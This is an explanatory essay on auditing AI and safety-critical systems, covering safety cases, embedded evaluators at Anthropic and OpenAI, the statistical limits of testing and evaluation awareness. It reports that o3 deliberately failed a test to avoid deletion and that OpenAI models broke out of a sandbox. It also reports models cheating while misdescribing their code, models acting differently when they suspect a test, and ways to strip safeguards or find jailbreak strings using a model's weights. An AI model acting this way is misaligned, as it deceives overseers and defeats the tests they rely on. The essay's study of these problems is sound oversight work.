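A safety case joins claims of this kind into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company that runs the platform has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for holes in it. A safety case for the ward alarm might, in outline, have four lines:

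1. Claim: on these wards, at current staffing levels, fewer patients deteriorate unnoticed with the alarm than with the paper chart.
2. Argument: the alarm pages early enough for a doctor to act, nurses answer the pages, and staff go back to the chart if the software fails.
3. Evidence: the six-month silent trial, records of how fast nurses responded on a pilot ward, and a drill in which engineers switched the alarm off.
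4. Limits: the case covers this version on these wards, and lapses if the supplier retrains the alarm.

Laying out the argument this way makes it easier to attack. The silent trial sent no pages, so the only evidence that nurses answer them comes from the pilot ward. If that ward had twice the usual number of nurses, the case has a serious gap.

AI companies have begun to publish similar documents. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with how much the company's models might speed up AI research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, given its sample size, the wording of its questions, and earlier research showing how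 hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Readers could learn from the review how well Anthropic had supported its conclusion, though not whether the conclusion was true.

A safety case can also fail when nobody tries hard to find its flaws. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who compiled the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because of its long record, and had missed the danger. The independent adviser had signed off the work without reading the reports.

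### What full disclosure would cost

People who put their trust in audited institutions want outside checking, but they mostly reject the simplest way to allow it, which is to publish everything and let anyone check. They do so because some disclosures help attackers, expose private data, or make a system easier to cheat.

The weights of a large language model are the clearest example. A chatbot refuses dangerous requests because its developers trained it to refuse, and anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The weights also help people find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. An attacker who sees only the replies has to try one wording after another. With the weights, he can calculate which word changes would most increase the probability that the model complies, make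 the best one, and repeat. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings found this way on public models often worked on closed ones too, so when one company publishes its weights, another company's model can become easier to attack.

Auditors want the same access to a model's weights that attackers want, and for almost the same purpose. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who uses the weights to check whether further training undermines the model's safeguards. An attacker would run the same experiment but use the result differently.

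Explanations can also let a rival copy a model. Suppose the alarm's score were a weighted sum of its 100 readings plus a constant. A rival who saw only the scores would need 101 well-chosen queries to work out the 100 weights and the constant. If each score came with an explanation of how much it would change per unit of each reading, the explanation would list the weights, and the rival would need only one query.

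A neural network takes more effort, but the method is similar. As long as the same units stay above zero, the network behaves like a weighted sum. When a small change in the readings switches on one more unit, the explanation jumps, and the size of the jump for each reading gives that unit's weights, up to a common scale. In 2018 Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, the number of queries needed depends on the number of hidden units, not the number of inputs.

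Some explanations reveal private information about people in the training data. The nurse's screen might justify a score by showing her the records of three similar past patients. Rudin's bird-recognition networks also display pieces of training pictures as explanations, but this is harmless because the pictures are of birds. Reza Shokri and colleagues found in 2021 that even explanations without examples can help someone work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If all the records came from a psychiatric clinic, that would reveal that the person was a patient there.

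People can also exploit a rule once they know it, although the damage depends on the rule. If a lender says it favors borrowers who pay their bills on time, it may get more reliable borrowers, but if it says it favors borrowers with landlines, people will install landlines. AI developers face a similar temptation with published tests, because they can train a model on the questions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

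Secrecy can also help developers who cheat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of a model on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4, and that the ranking let some companies choose which scores to publish. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance alone moves their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points above the model's true level. Publishing the number of attempts would remedy this, but the remedy for developers who train on test questions is to keep those questions secret, so a general rule for or against disclosure would be wrong in one of these cases.

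### The reply from open-source security

Security engineers have long dealt with arguments for secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Later cryptographers publish their ciphers and invite everyone to attack them. They argue that determined attackers will learn how a system works anyway, and that secrecy mainly keeps out the people who would report a flaw.

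TETRA, a radio standard that police forces and power companies use, shows that secrecy can hide security flaws. Its designers kept its encryption methods secret for more than twenty years. Dutch researchers reconstructed them and reported in 2023 that one method reduced an 80-bit key to 32 bits. An eavesdropper therefore had to try about 4 billion keys instead of about 10²⁴, and an ordinary computer can try 4 billion in minutes. Cryptographers would probably have caught the flaw quickly if the design had been published.

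Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. The Heartbleed bug sat in a widely used open-source security program for two years before researchers noticed it in 2014. The comparison with encryption also fits a model's weights badly. A bank can install a corrected version of flawed encryption software, and a user can replace a lost key. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so anyone who wants the flawed version can keep using it. Kerckhoffs's principle applies much better to test methods, safety cases and the design of monitoring systems, which companies can fix when an outsider finds a fault.

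The usual compromise is graded access, in which each group gets what it needs for its part of the checking. For the ward alarm, the public might see the error rates and incident reports, university researchers might query the alarm through a controlled connection, and an auditor might examine the weights and patient records on the supplier's premises. Other industries already work this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points to American patent lawsuits, in which experts for one side read the other side's source code on the owner's secured computers. They can't take copies away, and the owner logs every inspection. Charnock and colleagues argue that letting auditors into the building can be safer than giving them remote access, because an attacker could steal their passwords or break into their network.

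Graded access leaves the public dependent on what companies choose to release, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much they disclose. The index, produced by researchers based mainly at Stanford University, scores developers of large AI models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, but the two aren't directly comparable because the researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

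A point on the index shows that a company disclosed something, but this may be weak evidence that the disclosure is true. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of that edition, the scorers gave OpenAI a point for naming GPTBot, its program for collecting training pages from the web, and explaining how website owners can block it. Owners can check that claim against their own visitor logs. Most readers cannot check a company's published figure for the computing power it used. In O'Neill's terms, people can assess the first kind of information but not the second.

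### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models through a remote connection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses important risks. Evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but companies use new models internally long before that. Many risks also depend on a company's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by sending prompts to a model.

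During internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their restricted environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. In March, METR had sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks, and that person found previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitored its AI agents.

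In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman then promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the team's size and working arrangements. On 16 November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of two of these agreements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

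| Evaluator and host | Scope | Access | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff with employee-like access, on company equipment | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions | Anthropic; EconoTimes |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo Research; Mowshowitz |
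| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | Results on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions | Transluce |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes after OpenAI's redactions | Mowshowitz; NPR |
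| Goodfire at OpenAI | Finding and fixing problems in training by looking inside models | Researchers who analyse the models' internals | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main readers | Mowshowitz |

An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, equipment and workspace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first large assessment there, though it received free use of the company's models. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

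In September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection against retaliation, and the same access as senior employees who do similar work. OpenAI's scheme does well on the number of organisations. Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to meeting the access condition, and also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

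### How narrow is a narrow redaction?

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can remove evidence. For the first large assessment, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, up to the end of October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the previous period, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

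METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, but the terms were broad and allowed it to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms the important evidence it had to leave out.

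Readers therefore rely on METR's judgment of the result instead of Anthropic's. This is a real improvement, because METR took no payment and had publicly rejected one of Anthropic's arguments six months earlier. But readers can't check most of the evidence, so few outsiders can assess METR's conclusion. A second evaluator with the same access could confirm or dispute it without any further publication, which may be the best reason for the signatories' demand for several organisations.

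### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

Critics of OpenAI's scheme say it falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce agrees about its own part, saying that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These limits matter because employees can tell evaluators about things the evaluators have overlooked, and an employee with a complaint about OpenAI may not want the company to know.

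Apollo's team also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the team may report the refusal. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. Tomek Korbak, who was the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, called the September promise an overpromise that OpenAI wants to "quietly walk back". OpenAI had fired Korbak by then, so he may not be neutral, but the published terms support his main point.

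On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's limits on access could leave Apollo's team unable to say whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would detect it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This condition is easier to defend, because security researchers routinely give software companies the same chance, usually with a deadline.

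### Trying to prove a claim false

An evaluator who walks into a company and looks around may find something or nothing, and if she finds nothing it is hard to say what that means. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more definite task. The developer states its safety claims in advance, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo applies this to "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

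1. training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers;
2. demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so;
3. the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally;
4. if the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

Evaluators would need different evidence to test each claim. To test the one about training, they could search the training records for tasks in which the model earned a higher reward by switching off a monitor, and a single clear case would refute the claim.

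A single logged attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but the claim is almost impossible to prove because evaluators would have to read every log. Suppose they read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions out of a million and find no attempt. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows for some 300 attempts in the full million. Searching for suspicious sessions could work better than random sampling if the evaluators know what to look for.

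This view also depends on the claim that people or monitors can detect subversion. If a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace they recognise, the logs will look clean whether or not it tried. Evaluators should therefore test the claim early, for instance by planting known cases of subversion and counting how many the monitors catch.

This design suits graded access because a company and its evaluators can agree in advance which records are relevant to each claim. Its weakness is that a developer won't volunteer a claim about a danger it hasn't thought of. Von Arx's point about talking freely to employees applies here too, since employees may know which claims are missing.

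### An assurance profession

Few hospitals will ever host a team from METR, but they would hire an ordinary assurance firm if they could tell a good one from a bad one. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that 524 companies in Britain offered AI assurance and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

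The roadmap proposed turning this market into a profession. A group of professional bodies and other organisations would write a voluntary code of ethics, then a framework of the skills an AI auditor needs. The group would also work out what information clients should give auditors. Formal certification might come later. Keir Starmer's government, which ended in 2026, published the plan and also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

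Professional standards wouldn't by themselves make auditors independent. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts even though it was one of the world's most respected accounting firms, with a code of ethics and qualified staff. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. An auditor chosen and paid by an alarm supplier would also be tempted to please its client. Illinois now requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its law on AI safety frameworks, according to Charnock and colleagues, but the developers still choose the auditor.

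### When nobody has to act

Even an independent auditor with full access produces only information, which courts, regulators, journalists or citizens still have to understand and use. Diakopoulos considers this the central limit of auditing.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, respectively. The auditors had no power over the companies and could see only the software's outputs.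 But they named the companies and published exact figures that customers and reporters could understand, which is difficult to do in a heavily redacted report.

In addition to publicity, Charnock and colleagues recommend that each AI company make one senior employee answerable for the evaluators' findings, publish a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt, and let evaluators take serious concerns to its board and eventually to a government body. Transluce can already take concerns to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee could learn that an alignment test misses deception, but the terms of the pilot don't oblige OpenAI to fix the test or delay a model. Similarly, an auditor could report that the hospital's alarm misses patients with kidney disease, and the alarm may still miss them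 six months later if neither the contract nor any regulator requires a repair.

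## Can testing alone show how a system will behave?

An auditor has to test an alarm on enough patients with kidney disease before she can report that it misses them. The rarer the failure, the more patients she needs, and for the rarest and worst failures she often needs more than anyone can test. She also has to assume that the alarm will behave in use as it did in the test.

### What a clean record proves

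Suppose a hospital tests a ward alarm on 300 patients who deteriorate, and it catches all of them. The alarm could still miss other patients. An alarm that misses one such patient in 200 would have about a 22 per cent chance of catching all 300.

Statisticians ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record becomes implausible. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence:

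(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. With 300 patients and no misses, the hospital can rule out a miss rate above about 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000, it would need 3,000 patients and no misses.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for less serious events:

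| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

A self-driving fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test, because it would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. After a single death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

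Aviation's target for software that could bring down an airliner is roughly one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In 1993 the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that no practical test could confirm that a program meets it. Engineers would have to run the software for three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand. Running several separately written versions side by side doesn't solve the problem, because engineers then have to assume that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

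Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Suppose engineers start with no idea how often a program fails, then see it run for a year without failing. The chance that it will run another year without failing is only about one half. To justify more confidence, they need another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how the program works or how its developers built it.

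### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, puts the difference at 841 crashes and notes that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists.

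These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance typically shifts a count by roughly its square root, which is about 14 for a count of 185, so it can't explain a gap of 841.

The same miles provide much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, too few to distinguish a car that halves the risk from one that leaves it unchanged. The result also depends on which deaths analysts count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. If analysts exclude that death and there were no others, the upper limit on Waymo's estimated death rate over 271 million miles is about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. Including it raises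 the limit to 1.75. Excluding it seems reasonable because the Waymo was standing still, but analysts would then have to exclude similar deaths from the human figures.

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports an even larger reduction for serious crashes. These are rarer than injury crashes as a whole, so the estimate is based on fewer events and is less precise. It may still be more useful to someone deciding whether to allow the cars, because it more closely measures the harm that matters most.

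All of these results come from Waymo, and Loupia cautions that they depend on the method. The hardest part is choosing which human drivers to compare with, because city streets differ from rural highways and people don't report every crash to the police. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison covering roughly 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies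 Austin as an exception. An average over several cities can hide worse results in one of them, so a regulator in Austin should give most weight to the miles driven there.

Still, two separate analyses found that the cars crash far less often than people do, and neither required reading the software. For frequent harms, this strongly supports the view that tested reliability is enough.

### When the software changes along the way

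Waymo has updated its software over the years, so no single version drove all 271 million miles. If the current version had driven 20 million (an invented figure), it would have had about 14 injury crashes at the overall rates, compared with 76 for human drivers, which is still a clear difference. But if it had driven those miles without a death, we could conclude only that its death rate was no higher than 15 per 100 million miles, which is about 14 times the human rate.

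Analysts can count miles driven by earlier versions of the software as evidence about the current one only if they have reason to think the updates made nothing worse. Crash records can't provide that reason for harms as rare as deaths, but engineers may be able to by documenting what they changed and running the new software through simulations of earlier near-misses. The case for a low death rate therefore depends on development records as well as crash records, and outsiders need to know which version drove which miles.

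Butler and Finelli faced the same difficulty with aircraft software. When engineers repair a fault found in testing, they have a new program, and strictly speaking they have to start testing again from zero. They could keep counting the earlier tests if they assumed that repairs only improve a program, but programmers know from experience that repairs sometimes introduce new faults.

### A sepsis alarm in another hospital

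Even if the software stays the same, the cases a system handles in use may differ from those used to build or test it. This difference is called distribution shift. Suppose the ward alarm catches all 3,000 deteriorating patients in a trial, so its miss rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. If only 30 of those patients were on dialysis, the limit for dialysis patients alone is about 1 in 10. A kidney ward that buys the alarm because of the overall figure could therefore have a miss rate a hundred times higher than it expects.

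The share of an alarm's pages that are correct also depends on how many patients are sick. Suppose an alarm catches 80 per cent of patients who are about to deteriorate and wrongly pages for 10 per cent of the others. On a ward where one patient in five deteriorates, two pages in three are correct. On a ward where one in fifty does, only one page in seven is correct, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates, and nurses would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

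Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, sold a sepsis alarm that hundreds of them used. The alarm relied on logistic regression, which produces a formula people can read, but Epic kept the formula secret. The company built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 paper by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the paper examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, but only 12 per cent of those alerts were for patients who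 developed sepsis. Such an alarm is meant to help patients with sepsis whom doctors have not treated with antibiotics in time, and the model identified just 183 of them.

Wong and colleagues found the fault without the formula, using only the scores, the patients' records and a definition of sepsis. A silent trial could have found it before the hospital relied on the alarm.

Distribution shift explains only part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The two had defined sepsis differently, and Wong and colleagues ignored scores that came after sepsis had begun. Including scores from the first three hours after onset raised the AUC to 0.80. In 2024 Fahad Kamran, Donna Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested the model on about 77,000 hospital stays and found that its AUC fell to roughly chance level when they used only scores from before doctors had begun to respond to possible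 sepsis. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, like the hypothetical ward alarm that reacts when someone orders a lactate test. Outcome data exposed this subtler fault, but only because the researchers already suspected it and knew when doctors had ordered tests and treatment.

The pandemic gives a cleaner example of distribution shift. Wong and colleagues studied 24 hospitals that used the model and compared the weeks before and after their first Covid-19 cases. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35 per cent, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, and the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Michigan switched the model off in April 2020. The formula was the same, but hospitals were now treating patients with a new disease that no test from 2019 could have covered.

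Epic revised the model in 2022. STAT, a medical news site, reported that the company had changed the definition of sepsis and the data the model used, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital its own version, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the others.

### Systems that can recognise a test

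In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to run their pollution controls fully only during emissions tests, which the cars detected from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have exposed this, because the cars passed them all. Researchers found the discrepancy by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads.

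Large language models can come to treat tests differently without anyone programming them to. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It undermines the use of tests to predict behaviour, because a test's failure rate is only informative if the model would behave the same way outside the test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, in which OpenAI's model o3 took a chemistry test. A hidden note in the material stated that the developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set, so the score alone would have made it look bad at chemistry.

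In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an attempt to keep a model from becoming aware that it is being tested. The researchers removed every example that mentioned testing from an early stage of training, but this awareness still rose as training went on. Hobbhahn expects the same to happen wherever developers use reinforcement learning.

In early 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to test. Apollo found no blatant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites this as a notable case. Apollo was right not to report a pass, since a clean result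 from a model that keeps mentioning the test is weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

A model can recognise a test without saying so. O'Brien reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but said so unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Apollo's experience was the opposite, probably because it used different scenarios, so rates from different testers are hard to compare. Heidari and colleagues studied six smaller models whose internal activations distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. In at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies, the text gave no sign of this distinction. Testers who search transcripts for remarks about testing will therefore undercount how often models recognise tests.

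### Thirty-seven models and a change of wording

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chat transcripts to measure how well 37 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could tell tests from ordinary use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions improved this ability more than making it larger did.

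Some of the apparent skill came from recognising the distinctive formats that test questions often have, such as multiple choice. When Nayan and colleagues used another set of prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, the best AUC fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well dropped to about chance.

The researchers also put 200 harmful requests to 35 of the models, framing each one in different ways. On average, models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests. That fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2 per cent when it described the situation as real. In one mid-sized model, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points. A control experiment with harmless requests showed almost no change, so the measurement itself did not cause the differences.

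Nayan and colleagues conclude that test scores make models look safer than they are. Their averages only partly support this. The models were more careful when told that a grader was watching, as this conclusion implies, but they were just as careful when told that the situation was real. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons between framings were statistically significant. The study is good evidence that a few words can change a safety score, but it is weaker evidence about the most capable models, since none of the 37 models tested had more than 32 billion weights.

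*eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* also found, in 32,000 runs on six more capable models, that test-like wording predicted changes in how often models refused. The wording predicted these changes better than anything the models wrote about being in a test. These results are correlations, so some other feature of the test-like prompts might explain them.

### How much does awareness change?

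Claude Mythos 5.2 is one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice it made, according to its system card, the document that reports its safety tests. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. An investigator with tools that read the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal signs of awareness were connected to something the model did.

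*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system card leaves out the most important number, an estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. The "choice" in a given transcript might be to hold back from sabotage, or just to comment on the scenario.

Without that estimate, the audit's main results are hard to use. Suppose auditors saw misbehaviour in 2 of 100 transcripts (an invented figure) and awareness shaped a choice in 43 of them. If the model held back from misbehaving in all 43 because it suspected a test, the rate in real use could be as high as 45 per cent. If both cases of misbehaviour happened because the model thought nothing was at stake, the rate could be zero. Neither extreme is likely, but readers can't work out from the 43 per cent figure where in that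 range the true rate lies.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task that made cheating tempting. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two models as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is probably relevant to Mythos too. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But one line made a roughly fivefold difference, so Anthropic should run the same comparison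 across its whole audit.

The 3/n rule assumes that testers recognise every failure, but the experiment showed how easily even a careful tester can miss one. When peralice looked quickly through runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, she first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. She then looked more closely and found that the numbers in those descriptions differed from the numbers in the code.

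Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on AI and judgement, quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who placed the company's Gemini models in artificial scenarios. They found that the effect "depends on what the model thinks the environment is for". When a model treated a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game, it took more unethical actions, and in one case it treated blackmail as the puzzle's solution in its written reasoning. Test results can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it, so testers can't correct them by adding a fixed margin.

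Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Tests that match real use

The most direct remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from use, which limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between the two. Suppose a model misbehaves in 12 per cent of real sessions but only 2 per cent of tests, and a coin toss decides which kind of session an observer sees. An observer who guesses "real" if the model misbehaves and "test" if it doesn't will be right 55 per cent of the time, the average of 12 per cent and 98 per cent. In general, this method beats chance by half the difference between the two rates. So if nobody, including the model, can guess right more than 51 per cent of the time, the rates can differ by at most 2 percentage points.

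That would be much better than a range of zero to 45 per cent, but it would not help with rare failures. A model that sabotages one real session in 10,000 and never does so in tests would be well within the limit. Testers can also measure only how well the people and models they asked performed, not how well the best possible observer would.

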